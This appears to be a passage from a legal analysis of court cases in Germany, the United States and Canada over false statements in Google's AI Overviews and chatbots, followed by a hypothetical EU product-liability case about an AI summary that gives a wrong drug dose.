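PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* describes the result as the end of an immunity that Google had held in Germany since the early 2000s. The immunity mattered less for this order than that suggests because, as the judges pointed out, Article 6 expressly allows courts to order a host to end or prevent a violation. It would matter more if the publishers sued for damages.

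### What the court ordered and what it refused

The order bans eight claims about the publishing house and seven about GeraMond, including allegations of scams, subscription traps and a connection with the other business. For each future breach, a court can fine Google up to €250,000 or order the detention of its managers for up to six months. The publishers had asked only for an order to stop, so they received no damages, and the judgment gives no figure for lost sales.

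Google has to pay 80% of the court costs and 80% of the publishers' legal fees. Each publisher pays 10% of the court costs.

The offending overviews had disappeared by the time of the judgment, but that didn't help Google, because it had not signed the undertaking and, by its own account, its software might show the claims again. The judges also refused to limit the ban to Germany, because courts in other EU countries recognise judgments of this kind.

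Each publisher lost on two claims, one of which was that it worked with a debt-collection agency. The court didn't consider this claim damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers had offered no evidence that it was false.

The other was that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and used debt collection. According to the court, neither overview contained this statement, and readers might at most infer it for themselves. This is puzzling because the first overview, which the judgment reproduces, ends by warning of a known scheme that works in exactly this way. Perhaps the judges took the warning to describe the scheme and not the publishers, but they didn't say so.

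### Google's case and the appeal

Besides arguing that people should check the links, Google produced reviews and forum posts in which customers complained about subscriptions they had paid for but not received, unjustified payment reminders, and changes of name and web address. It argued that the overview reflected what people had written online, and that the publishers had never explained why most of the claims were untrue.

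The court replied that anonymous reviews don't prove what they allege. Because the claims could seriously damage a business, Google had to show that they were true, and it hadn't. The judges therefore treated the claims as untrue for this case, but they did not find that no customer ever had a bad experience. These were urgent proceedings, in which the parties rely largely on documents and sworn statements. A full trial could reach a different result on some of the customer complaints. A different result is less likely on the alleged connection with the other business, because the publishers denied it in a sworn statement and Google offered no evidence for it.

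At the hearing Google also argued that liability of this kind would make AI in search impossible. The court said Google had neither explained nor substantiated this. Preventing a repeat is still difficult in practice, because Gemini can generate the same accusation in many different wordings and Google can't easily guarantee that none of them will reappear. But Google can decide not to show overviews for particular searches, as it did for two searches about liver tests after the Guardian's investigation. Doing the same for a company's name would do Google little harm and leave the links in place.

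After the ruling became public in June, Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). A spokesperson said the company invests heavily in quality so that "the vast majority of answers provide accurate information."

The ruling is not yet final. The English translation calls it a "Final Judgment", but the German term means only that it ended the case before that court. The ruling is also provisional, and TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that the dispute still has to go through full proceedings unless Google accepts the injunction. No appeal decision appears to have come out by early December 2026.

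German procedure doesn't allow an urgent case like this one to reach the Federal Court of Justice, but the court may rule on the issue in a different case. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, points to a ruling of 12 May 2026 in which the Hamm Higher Regional Court based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal.

### The Frankfurt decision on a medical overview

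Google had won an earlier German case over an AI Overview. On 10 September 2025 the Frankfurt Regional Court rejected an application by a group of plastic surgeons who objected to an overview about penis enlargement. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the text, read in its full context, was "ultimately not false".

The Munich publishers complained about damage to their reputation, but the surgeons in the Frankfurt case relied on competition law, which restricts what a dominant company may do to other businesses. The court accepted that Google dominates search and that AI Overviews can affect competition by reducing clicks to websites. It also said that a false overview could in principle be unlawful obstruction. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* connects the case with this loss of visitors, known as the "zero-click" problem.

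This route could help businesses that an overview harms without describing them. A false statement about an operation doesn't defame any particular surgeon, but surgeons who perform it might still lose patients. The route looks less promising for a source that loses visitors to an accurate summary, since the surgeons' claim failed once the court decided that the text was not false.

The two courts' approaches to reading an overview are compatible. The Frankfurt judges considered the whole text, and the Munich judges asked what a reader would understand without opening the links. Google may therefore avoid liability if the overview itself contains the correction, but probably not if the reader has to click a link to find it.

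### Whether it mattered that nobody asked for the overview

In its judgment, the Munich court didn't address whether readers had consented to AI Overviews or could switch them off. It mentioned autocomplete but didn't base Google's liability on the fact that Google had suggested the search. The overviews described the publishers, whose right to an accurate account of their business didn't depend on how a reader came to see it.

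One way to test this is to go through the court's arguments again as if AI Overviews were opt-in. The second column gives this report's assessment of each argument, since the court didn't consider the question.

| The court's argument | If only people who had opted in saw AI Overviews |
|---|---|
| The overview uses its own words and structure | No change |
| It makes claims found in no linked page | No change |
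| Google controls the system | No change |
| It isn't essential for using the internet | Slightly stronger, because many people would visibly manage without it |
| The chance to check the links is no excuse | Slightly weaker, because these readers would know they had chosen an AI tool |
| The victim would otherwise lack a remedy | No change |

The "not essential" argument comes closest to the complaint that nobody asked for the feature, but the court was asking whether people could use the internet without AI Overviews. Its answer would have been the same if every user had wanted them. German courts do protect the ordinary ranking of search results, even though nobody requests or consents to a particular ranking, because people need some way to find pages.

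Commentators disagree about how important this argument was to the judgment. Vetrugno treats it as central, writing that once the feature is dispensable "the privilege falls with it." PPC Land leaves it out of the three grounds it lists, which are the overview's own words, the claims without a source and the missing remedy. The structure of the judgment supports PPC Land's reading, because the court decided that the overview was Google's own statement before it considered whether anyone needed it. The "not essential" point then helped to explain why Google couldn't rely on an exemption designed for search results.

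A later case, before the Aachen Regional Court in September 2026, comes close to testing the question directly. It concerned AI Mode, a separate section of Google Search that gives detailed AI-written answers and that people generally have to open themselves. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes how a search for a doctor's name and the German word for a suspension from work produced an account of a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which involved a different former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the day he learned of it, but Google replied that it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter also failed.

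On 24 September, less than four weeks after the doctor's first complaint, the court banned the three versions of the text that he had challenged. It followed the Munich reasoning and remarked that Google could have found the error by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. Users have more choice about using AI Mode, but that made no difference to the result. As in Munich, Google had ignored complaints, so the case doesn't show what would happen if nobody had complained. Vetrugno also notes that in September 2025 a Hamburg court applied the law on personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication, and people use chatbots because they want an AI answer.

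Google won a Berlin case that also concerned AI Overviews. A perfume maker complained that overviews named its brands while recommending cheaper imitations of its scents. On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, Berlin Regional Court II held that Google had not used the trademarks in its own commercial communication. According to SKW Schwarz, the court regarded the overviews as a search format because they largely reflected the ordinary search results and linked each statement to one of them. The two rulings can coexist because trademark law addresses a narrower question than the law on reputation. Users had not requested the overviews in either case. The outcomes differed because of the legal claim and how closely the text followed its sources.

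The "not essential" argument may also become harder to make. The Munich judges could say that Google's search engine worked without overviews because the links still appeared below them. If Google made those links harder to reach, people might come to depend on its AI answers to find anything. Google would then have a better claim to the search-engine exemption, but only because of a change it had made itself. The court's other reasons, that Google's software wrote the accusation and that only Google could change the software, would still apply.

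## Defamation claims in the United States and Canada

Unlike the publishers who sued Google in Munich, an American claimant usually has to show that the defendant was careless, and may also have to overcome Section 230's protection for online services. Two American courts have discussed AI and defamation in some detail, in cases mainly about chatbots. Two claims over unrequested AI Overviews had stronger facts, but neither has produced a ruling on whether Google is liable.

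### What a claimant has to prove

A defamation claimant in the United States generally has to show a false and damaging statement of fact, publication, fault and damage, though the details vary by state.

A statement of fact is one that a reasonable reader could take literally, so an obvious joke doesn't count. Publication means only that at least one person other than the claimant received the statement. A person who asks a chatbot about themselves and reads a false statement has no claim until someone else reads it too.

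The degree of fault a claimant must show depends on who the claimant is. A private person or company normally has to show negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to show "actual malice", which the Supreme Court defined in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) as knowing that the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Actual malice doesn't require spite, but the claimant eventually needs clear and convincing evidence of it. Damage can be lost business, a worse reputation or emotional distress, and some states presume it for especially serious accusations.

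Claimants have to prove less under Canadian law outside Quebec. Once a claimant shows that damaging words about them reached someone else, the courts presume that the words were false and did harm. The claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, and the defendant has to establish a defence such as truth.

Whether anyone requested a statement could affect whether it counts as published, whether readers believe it, and whether the defendant is at fault. It does not affect whether the statement is false.

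### Wolf River Electric and the invented lawsuit

Wolf River Electric sells and installs solar panels in Minnesota. On 2 September 2024, its employees discovered that Google's AI overview was showing people false claims about the company. *Wolf River Google AI Lawsuit* (2025), the complaint Wolf River Electric later filed, reproduces the overview's text. Citing "recent news reports", the overview stated that the company was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. It also stated that Wolf River had misled customers about savings and tricked homeowners into contracts with hidden fees.

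The attorney general had never sued Wolf River. He had sued other solar businesses in 2022, and Google's software apparently linked that case to Wolf River by mistake. The details varied between searches: one version dated the lawsuit to 2022, another dated it to March 2024, and a third implied that Wolf River was among the companies whose settlements had returned more than $300,000 to consumers.

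The overview linked to four pages as support. PPC Land reports that none of Google's sources mentioned Wolf River, but in its complaint the company claims this only about the attorney general's press release and a local news article. At least one of the customer reviews that Google linked elsewhere in the text was about Wolf River. So the lawsuit described in the overview was invented, but some of the milder criticism may have had a source, which could matter under Section 230.

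When people typed the company's name, Google's autocomplete suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" and several longer versions, even if they weren't looking for a lawsuit. Google says these predictions reflect real searches. If so, people who had heard the rumour and looked it up may have made the suggestion more likely to appear to others.

Wolf River can point to customers who cancelled because they believed the story. On 3 March 2025, one cancelled a $39,680 solar system after searching for the company on Google. Two days later, another ended a $150,000 contract, even though the chief executive had explained that the claims were false. On 11 March, a non-profit dropped projects worth about $174,000, citing lawsuits with the attorney general's office. PPC Land puts the total value of the cancelled contracts that the company cites at $388,000.

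A letter served on Google with the complaint put Wolf River's 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and a later filing estimated total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The cancelled contracts come to less than 2% of the $24.7 million, so Wolf River will have to show that the overviews also drove away customers who never explained why they went elsewhere.

*Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, rates Wolf River's case against Google as considerably stronger than earlier ones. Wolf River appears not to be a public figure, so it needs to prove only negligence, and it has evidence of actual financial loss.

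No court had reached those questions when the post appeared. Wolf River sued in Minnesota state court in March 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court in June. In January 2026, without ruling on defamation, federal judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it. That period began when Google received the letter claiming $24.7 million.

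### Ashley MacIsaac's cancelled concert

MacIsaac learned of Google's overview about him in December 2025, when the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, confronted him with it and cancelled his concert. According to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*, the overview listed convictions for sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm. It also listed him as being on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac has said the claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. The First Nation later apologised publicly. MacIsaac said he feared for his safety on stage when he next performed.

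In February 2026 he sued Google in Ontario for C$1.5 million. He argued that the overview had a defective design and that Google knew, or ought to have known, that it could return untrue information. According to the Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google*, he also relied on "foreseeable republication", the principle that someone who publishes a defamatory claim may be liable when other people predictably repeat it. He also argued that Google should not owe less because software, rather than a human spokesperson, had made the accusation.

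A notice of discontinuance ended MacIsaac's lawsuit on 29 July 2026, so no court will rule on these arguments in his case as it stands. According to *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026), the notice gives no reason, and neither MacIsaac nor Google answered questions about it. MacIsaac may have settled privately, dropped the case because of its cost, or changed his mind.

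The discontinuance ended what might have been a very good test case. An identifiable reader had seen the overview, believed it and cancelled a booking because of it. Because the case was in Ontario, MacIsaac would not have needed to prove carelessness by Google to recover ordinary compensation, though it would have mattered for the punitive damages he also wanted.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The Walters case involved AI output that the user had requested. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, the chatbot produced a fictional account in which someone had accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, although Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, had found the story suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it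 was false.

On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, lists three independent grounds for the ruling: the answer had no defamatory meaning, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters had no damages to recover.

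Cason decided that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as "actual facts". She relied partly on OpenAI's general disclaimers, but Riehl had also received much more specific warnings. AEI quotes her finding that ChatGPT had told him it could not open the link to the lawsuit and had no information about the period when it was filed. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains that the judge separately found he did not believe the accusation.

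The most important uncertainty in the ruling is how much the general disclaimers contributed to the outcome. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, observes that if disclaimers are enough by themselves, lawsuits of this type will fail, because every AI company can add one. Walters had warned the court about this. His brief, quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …".

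The comparison suits a standing notice that the AI may make mistakes, because such a notice doesn't identify which sentences to doubt, and most of what the reader sees will be true. It fits Riehl's case less well, since the chatbot had told him that it couldn't read the document it then claimed to summarise. The safer reading of the case is that the claim failed because a sceptical and experienced reader had received specific warnings.

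Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to hallucinate was negligent in itself. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, making OpenAI liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors". Walters needed to show what a reasonable company would have done differently, but he offered no evidence of this. He also failed to rebut OpenAI's expert, who described its efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. This failure helped defeat his claim of actual malice, which he needed because Cason classed him as a public figure. Goldman's blog points out a weakness in using industry practice as the measure, since a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the standard by which courts would judge it.

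The last ground was that Walters could not recover damages. He conceded that he had suffered no actual damage, and he couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

The ruling came from a Georgia trial court, so it doesn't bind courts in other states. It also leaves open whether a company is liable when a reader believes the output, or when someone has already told the company that the output is false. Cason didn't need to decide either question, because Riehl didn't believe the answer and Walters had not complained to OpenAI.

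### Starbuck v. Google

According to his lawsuit, Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, publicly alerted Google in December 2023 that its chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him about it and wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google merged Bard into Gemini that month. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

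He sued in Delaware over 22 statements that Google's AI allegedly made after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations of rape and claims that he had been convicted of assault and had pleaded guilty over a shooting. Google doesn't contend that any of the 22 statements is true. Bard's earlier statements are background to the case and not among the 22, although Claims Journal describes the case as being about them.

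On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). It is easy to read too much into the opinion, because at this stage a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, and in Delaware a case continues if success is possible, even if it is improbable. Adams rejected Google's three arguments for dismissal, about publication, actual malice and damages, on that basis.

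Google argued that Starbuck hadn't said who received the 22 statements. He mentioned his children and colleagues, and two unnamed people who had approached him about things Google's AI had told them. He also said the AI had admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constantly lying. Adams replied that she couldn't assume it never told the truth. The figure will be hard to rely on later, because a chatbot doesn't normally have access to records of other people's conversations, and the number may well be another hallucination. Adams noted that proving publication could be a challenge. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that they would probably have to name the two people so that lawyers could question them.

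Google also relied on Walters, but Adams distinguished that case because the Georgia judge had ruled after the parties gathered evidence. The states' laws also differ. Delaware requires proof that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, but not that a reader believed it. Riehl's private disbelief would therefore not have been enough to defeat a Delaware claim, although the specific warnings he received might have been.

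Google asked the judge to consider its disclaimers, but she declined because she had no evidence of what they said or who had seen them. She did not hold that they were ineffective. She also noted that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim that the falsehood was intentional.

Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built its AI to defame him. His main evidence is again the AI's own output, which described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but let it proceed. Starbuck's letters to Google are more conventional evidence of actual malice, and probably better.

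On damages, she held that his alleged distress, including fear of an attack on his family, was enough under either Delaware or Tennessee law, so she didn't have to choose between them.

Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output "can be defamatory", so Adams didn't decide that basic issue. She also didn't rule on Section 230. She used the name "Google AI" for all of the company's AI tools, without considering whether each statement came from a chatbot or appeared unrequested.

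Starbuck's success so far differs less from the Walters case than it seems to. Haynes Boone notes that the Georgia court also refused, without giving reasons, to dismiss that case, and Walters lost once there was evidence to examine.

Starbuck may never have to reach that stage. His earlier lawsuit against Meta, over false statements by its AI, settled in August 2025, and Meta took him on as an adviser. Nina Brown, a media law professor at Syracuse University, told PPC Land's source that she expects AI companies to settle when they look vulnerable. If she is right, full rulings will tend to come from weak cases like Walters, and courts will have few chances to rule on claims backed by good evidence.

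### Section 230 and information "provided by another"

Section 230 could defeat an American defamation claim over an AI Overview before a court considers fault. Under its central sentence, which Schneier and Sanders quote, no provider of an "interactive computer service" shall be treated as the "publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider". Google Search is such a service, and a defamation claim treats Google as a publisher or speaker, so the dispute is about whether someone else provided the information.

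Google's strongest argument is that Section 230 covers information from other people, not only their exact words. If a customer writes in a review that a salesperson pressured them, and an overview says the same thing more briefly, the information still came from the customer. Courts have also protected Google when its software changed how other people's material looked or what it seemed to mean. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016), a search result ran together text about two separate court cases, so that a man's name appeared beside the words "indecency with a child". A federal appeals court held that Section 230 still protected Google. In Marshall's Locksmith v. Google (2019), another appeals court protected map pins that Google's software had generated from location details on the websites of allegedly fraudulent locksmiths. By this argument, an overview is a more advanced way of organising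 what other people have published.

The claimant's strongest argument comes from the statute's definition of an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. More than one party can meet that definition, so showing that websites supplied some of the material doesn't protect Google. In Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The statement that the attorney general was suing the company made the Wolf River overview defamatory. If the complaint is accurate, none of the linked pages contained that statement, and Google would struggle to identify anyone else who provided it.

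Google could cite O'Kroley, where the damaging connection also came from its software. But every word in that search result came from a legal publication, and readers had to infer the connection themselves. In the Wolf River overview, Gemini wrote a complete sentence stating the connection. Claimants seem to have the better argument when the software invents a claim, as it did here, while Google seems to have the better argument when an overview faithfully paraphrases a defamatory review. Wolf River may therefore have a stronger case over the nonexistent lawsuit than over the reports of pushy salespeople.

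Under the wording, it does not matter whether the reader asked for the information. A request might still help a chatbot company slightly, because a user who types an accusation and asks the chatbot to elaborate has arguably provided some of the information in the answer. But someone who searches Google for a company's name has provided nothing damaging, and if the search includes the word "lawsuit," Google may have suggested it.

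### What changes once the company knows

If Section 230 does apply, Google keeps its protection even if it leaves a falsehood up after a complaint. American courts have applied this rule to online services since Zeran v. America Online (1997), and it protects them more than a notice-and-takedown rule would.

If Section 230 doesn't apply, prior notice to Google can decide a defamation case, because fault is otherwise hard to prove. Nobody at Google reads an overview before it appears, so a claimant who must show that someone knew it was false, or ought to have known, has no obvious person to point to. After a complaint, someone at the company knows that a particular accusation is appearing in overviews and that the person described denies it. If the accusation appears again, the claimant can argue that Google allowed this knowingly or carelessly.

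The reasoning that defeated Walters's claim also doesn't apply here. Cason held that a company isn't negligent merely because it knows its product can make mistakes. A company that knows its product is making a specific mistake about a specific business is in a different position, and it can take an obvious precaution.

Public figures must also show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind, and proving that the organisation received a letter isn't enough. Google argued that Starbuck had written to its lawyers, not to the engineers who could change the output. Adams would not assume that the legal department had no responsibility for policing the AI, but Starbuck will eventually have to identify a responsible person who had that state of mind.

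He will also have to show that his letters were about the statements he is suing over. Adams hadn't seen the letters, and said only that they might have identified the same 22 statements. If they complained about false sexual assault claims, they would not by themselves show that Google knew its AI would later generate a false claim about a shooting. Notice is less useful when a model keeps producing new falsehoods about the same person, unless courts accept that a warning about some of them counts as notice of the rest.

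Google has said that it "acted quickly to fix it" after learning of the error. Yet on 11 November 2025, almost eight months after Google received Wolf River's complaint on 14 March, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced the false claim about the attorney general, according to PPC Land. This delay looks like good evidence of negligence, but the three cancellations described above came before it, between 3 and 11 March. To recover those losses, Wolf River has to show either that it had alerted Google earlier or that Google was negligent before anyone complained.

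### Whether it helps that nobody asked

The legal test for publication is the same whether or not anyone requested the AI's answer, since one reader is enough, but publication can be much easier to prove when nobody had to ask. ChatGPT gave the story about Walters to one man in one conversation, and Starbuck has to find people who asked Google's AI a question that produced the statements about him. The overviews about Wolf River and MacIsaac appeared for anyone who searched for them, including customers and concert organisers, who are the people most likely to look up a business or a performer. Tedone points out that AI answers vary from one user to the next, which makes it hard to measure how far a statement has spread. Overviews vary too, but the different versions about Wolf River repeated the same central accusation.

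But the advantage comes from the size and nature of the audience. If thousands of people asked a chatbot about Wolf River and it described the same fictional lawsuit to each of them, the company could show publication just as well.

An unrequested overview probably helps the claimant more on the question of whether readers believed the statement. Riehl had chosen to use ChatGPT, knew how it tended to behave and had seen it fail at the task several times. Someone who looks up a solar company sees a confidently worded paragraph that cites news reports and has links beside it. According to PPC Land, some overviews carried a disclaimer saying that generative AI was experimental and advising people to consult a professional for legal advice, but readers had to click "Show more" to see it. Wolf River argues that even this notice gave no hint that the text might be false. A court that followed Walters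 closely would have to ask what a reasonable searcher knew, and could easily reach the opposite result.

But the court's decision depends on what the reader knew and was told. If Riehl had come across the same accusation in an AI Overview, he would still have doubted it, because he was a member of the foundation's board. If the customer with the $150,000 contract had asked ChatGPT whether Wolf River was facing a lawsuit and believed the answer, the loss would have been the same. As people get used to AI Overviews, Google will also be able to argue that searchers know the weaknesses of AI answers as well as chatbot users do. Tedone expects the opposite, that people will trust AI answers more and check them less as the tools improve.

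The fact that users never asked for an overview could help a claimant most in proving fault, although none of these courts has considered the argument. A chatbot has to respond somehow to whatever people type, and its maker can't foresee every question, but Google can leave an overview out. A claimant like Wolf River could therefore give a concrete account of what a reasonable company would have done, which Walters lacked. It could argue that a reasonable company would show only the links when someone searches for a business together with the word "lawsuit", or check that at least one linked page names the business as a defendant. Google would reply that many such overviews are accurate and useful. A jury would then have to weigh that usefulness against the burden of a check that, on Wolf River's account, the overview would have failed.

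## Product liability when a built-in AI answer injures a reader

Wolf River and MacIsaac sued over what an AI Overview told other people about them. A reader who is harmed by acting on a wrong answer has a different kind of claim, and product liability may be the best route for it. Researchers and journalists have found dangerous health answers in AI Overviews, but no court seems to have ruled yet on a physical injury caused by a built-in AI feature. A hypothetical case can still illustrate the difficulties.

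### A hypothetical overdose

In this hypothetical, a phone maker sends an update to customers in Europe and the United States in February 2027. The update switches on a feature that summarizes messages from clinics and pharmacies on the lock screen. One reader, who bought the phone in summer 2026, has arthritis and has just started taking methotrexate. Arthritis patients take this drug once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. The clinic's message gives the dose as 15 mg once a week, but the summary shows 15 mg once a day, above a line in small type that reads "Summaries may contain mistakes." The reader follows the summary for six days and ends up in hospital.

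The reader never asked for a summary and didn't know the update had added one. The clinic's message was correct, so the maker can't blame the source.

### Software, free features and phones already sold

In the EU, the reader would rely on the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless.

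The new definition of a product expressly includes software. Software counts whether it runs on the phone or on the maker's servers, so the definition seems to cover AI Overviews as well as the health summary. The reader doesn't need to have paid extra, because a product supplied in the course of business counts "whether in return for payment or free of charge".

The date is more of a problem, because the reader bought the phone before 9 December 2026 and the 1985 rules still apply to products that were already on the market by then. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether those rules cover software. To get around this, the reader could argue that the health summary is a separate piece of software, which the maker first supplied in February 2027, or that the update was a "substantial modification", which would make the phone count as a new product from the day of the update. Unless product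 safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original purpose or performance in a way the maker didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. An update that makes a phone start giving dosage information arguably meets both conditions, unless the maker had planned the feature from the start.

AI Overviews, which Google was already showing in Germany by January 2026, would raise the same question. Google could argue that the old rules still apply to them. An injured reader could reply that Google had since replaced the underlying model, and that this was a substantial modification.

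### Krone and the exclusion of information

The phone maker's best defence comes from recital 13, in the Directive's explanatory introduction. According to the recital, "Information is not, however, to be considered a product", and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The maker would argue that its software ran properly and that the sentence it produced is information.

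The leading case is Krone, which the EU's Court of Justice decided under the 1985 rules. On 31 December 2016, the Austrian newspaper Kronen-Zeitung printed a herbalist's tip to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish to the skin. The article gave the time as two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. She sued the publisher and lost in two Austrian courts. Austria's supreme court asked the Court of Justice whether a newspaper containing a wrong health tip could be a defective product.

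The court's adviser, Advocate General Hogan, thought it clearly could not, because he regarded the claim as being about a service, namely advice to consumers (2TG, *VI v KRONE*, 2021). The judges agreed. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the article did not make the newspaper defective, so neither its publisher nor its printer was liable without fault. The case note *Newspaper advice that causes damage is not covered* says the court considered the advice unrelated to the printed newspaper. Another commentary, *Product Liability for Information products?*, accepts the result but not all of the court's arguments.

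The health summary and the horseradish tip both gave the wrong unit of time, and in each case a patient followed the instruction. If a newspaper had printed the same sentence about methotrexate, its publisher would not have been strictly liable under Krone.

But the newspaper in Krone only carried the advice. A copy with the correct advice would have been the same object, made in the same way. The phone software is meant to write the summary, and in doing so it turned a correct dose into a dangerous one. One reason Recital 13 gives for covering software is that it can cause damage "through its execution". Its examples of excluded information, such as media files and e-books, have fixed contents before anyone opens them.

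The Directive also covers some things whose only output is information. One recital's example of a product meant to prevent damage is a smoke alarm, which only alerts people to smoke. Another recital lists services that can count as components of a product, including traffic data for a navigation system and health monitoring through a device's sensors. In each case a person still has to notice the information and act on it. It would be odd to hold a phone maker liable for displaying the wrong heart rate but not for displaying the wrong dose.

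The maker could object that if every sentence software generates is part of a product, an AI answer about mushrooms falls under strict liability while a book containing the same words does not. The legislators knew about AI when they wrote the exclusion, and they made no exception for machine-generated text.

The reader has the better argument in this hypothetical, because the software introduced the error. It also helps the reader that the exclusion of information appears only in a recital. The Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret a directive, but they can't override its articles, and the article that defines a product includes software without mentioning information. The reader's case would be much weaker if the clinic had made the mistake and the summary had repeated it accurately. Summaries of unreliable web pages fall between these two cases, because the content was wrong but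 the maker's software chose it.

### When a wrong summary makes the software defective

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large is entitled to expect, so it doesn't matter whether the injured reader trusted AI. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presents the product, its foreseeable uses, and the needs of the group it is meant for.

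People can be entitled to expect more of a product than they have learned to put up with, even if everyone knows AI makes mistakes, as the maker would point out. Presenting a feature as a health summary invites people to rely on it for their health, and some of them will be old or seriously ill.

It is harder to say whether one wrong dose is enough to prove a defect. The European Parliament and Council use the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use to explain when courts should presume a defect. It wouldn't matter how many other bottles from the factory were sound. The reader would compare the summary to that bottle. The maker would answer that the product is the software, that every customer has the same software, and that it gets the dose right in, say, 99,999 cases out of 100,000. If a court accepts this, the reader has to show that the system as a whole is less safe than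 the public may expect, and the court has to decide what error rate is acceptable. The Directive doesn't settle which comparison is right. For doses of a drug like methotrexate, the acceptable rate would in any case be very low, since the reader can open the original message with one tap.

The warning about possible mistakes would not help the maker much. According to the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as mistakes people make when they aren't concentrating. Glancing at a lock screen without opening the full message is surely foreseeable, because the feature is designed to allow it.

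The maker also could not excuse itself by saying that nobody programmed the error. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. The law allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge at the time, but this defence would be difficult to use for hallucinations, which researchers have written about for years.

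If the maker fixes the feature a week later, the fix doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

### Updates and other companies' models

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. That defence made sense for a product like a kettle, which doesn't change after it is sold, but a phone maker can change its product every month. The new Directive removes the defence for defects caused by software or updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has that control if it supplies the update, agrees to someone else supplying it, or is able to supply updates.

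This part of the Directive suits unrequested features best, because the phone was safe in this respect when the reader bought it and the maker then added the hazard. The rule depends on who controls the software, so it would apply equally if the update had only installed the feature and left the reader to switch it on.

Many phone makers use a language model from another company. If that model is a defective component, the reader can claim the full amount from either company, and the two can settle afterwards who pays. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the reader can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Terms of use can't limit or exclude liability under the Directive.

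### Proving what happened inside the phone

The reader knows what the screen showed but not why. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The most useful evidence here would be the maker's tests on messages about medicines, earlier complaints about wrong doses, and any internal discussion of whether to leave such messages out. The maker may also have to compile documents that don't yet exist. Courts can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees the evidence.

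The court presumes that the product was defective if the maker fails to disclose what it must, if the product breached mandatory safety rules, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage. In complicated cases where the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the reader only has to show that it is likely. The European Parliament and Council mention machine learning as a possible source of this difficulty, and add that claimants don't have to explain how the AI works. The maker can try to rebut each presumption.

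Even under these rules, the reader's most basic problem is proving what the summary said. Lock-screen summaries disappear, and the same message may produce a different summary the next time. A reader without a screenshot would need a record from the phone or the maker's servers, which may not exist. Once the reader has shown that the summary gave the wrong dose, the link to the injury should be easy to prove, because six daily doses of methotrexate are well known to cause this kind of harm.

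### Compensation and the reader's own fault

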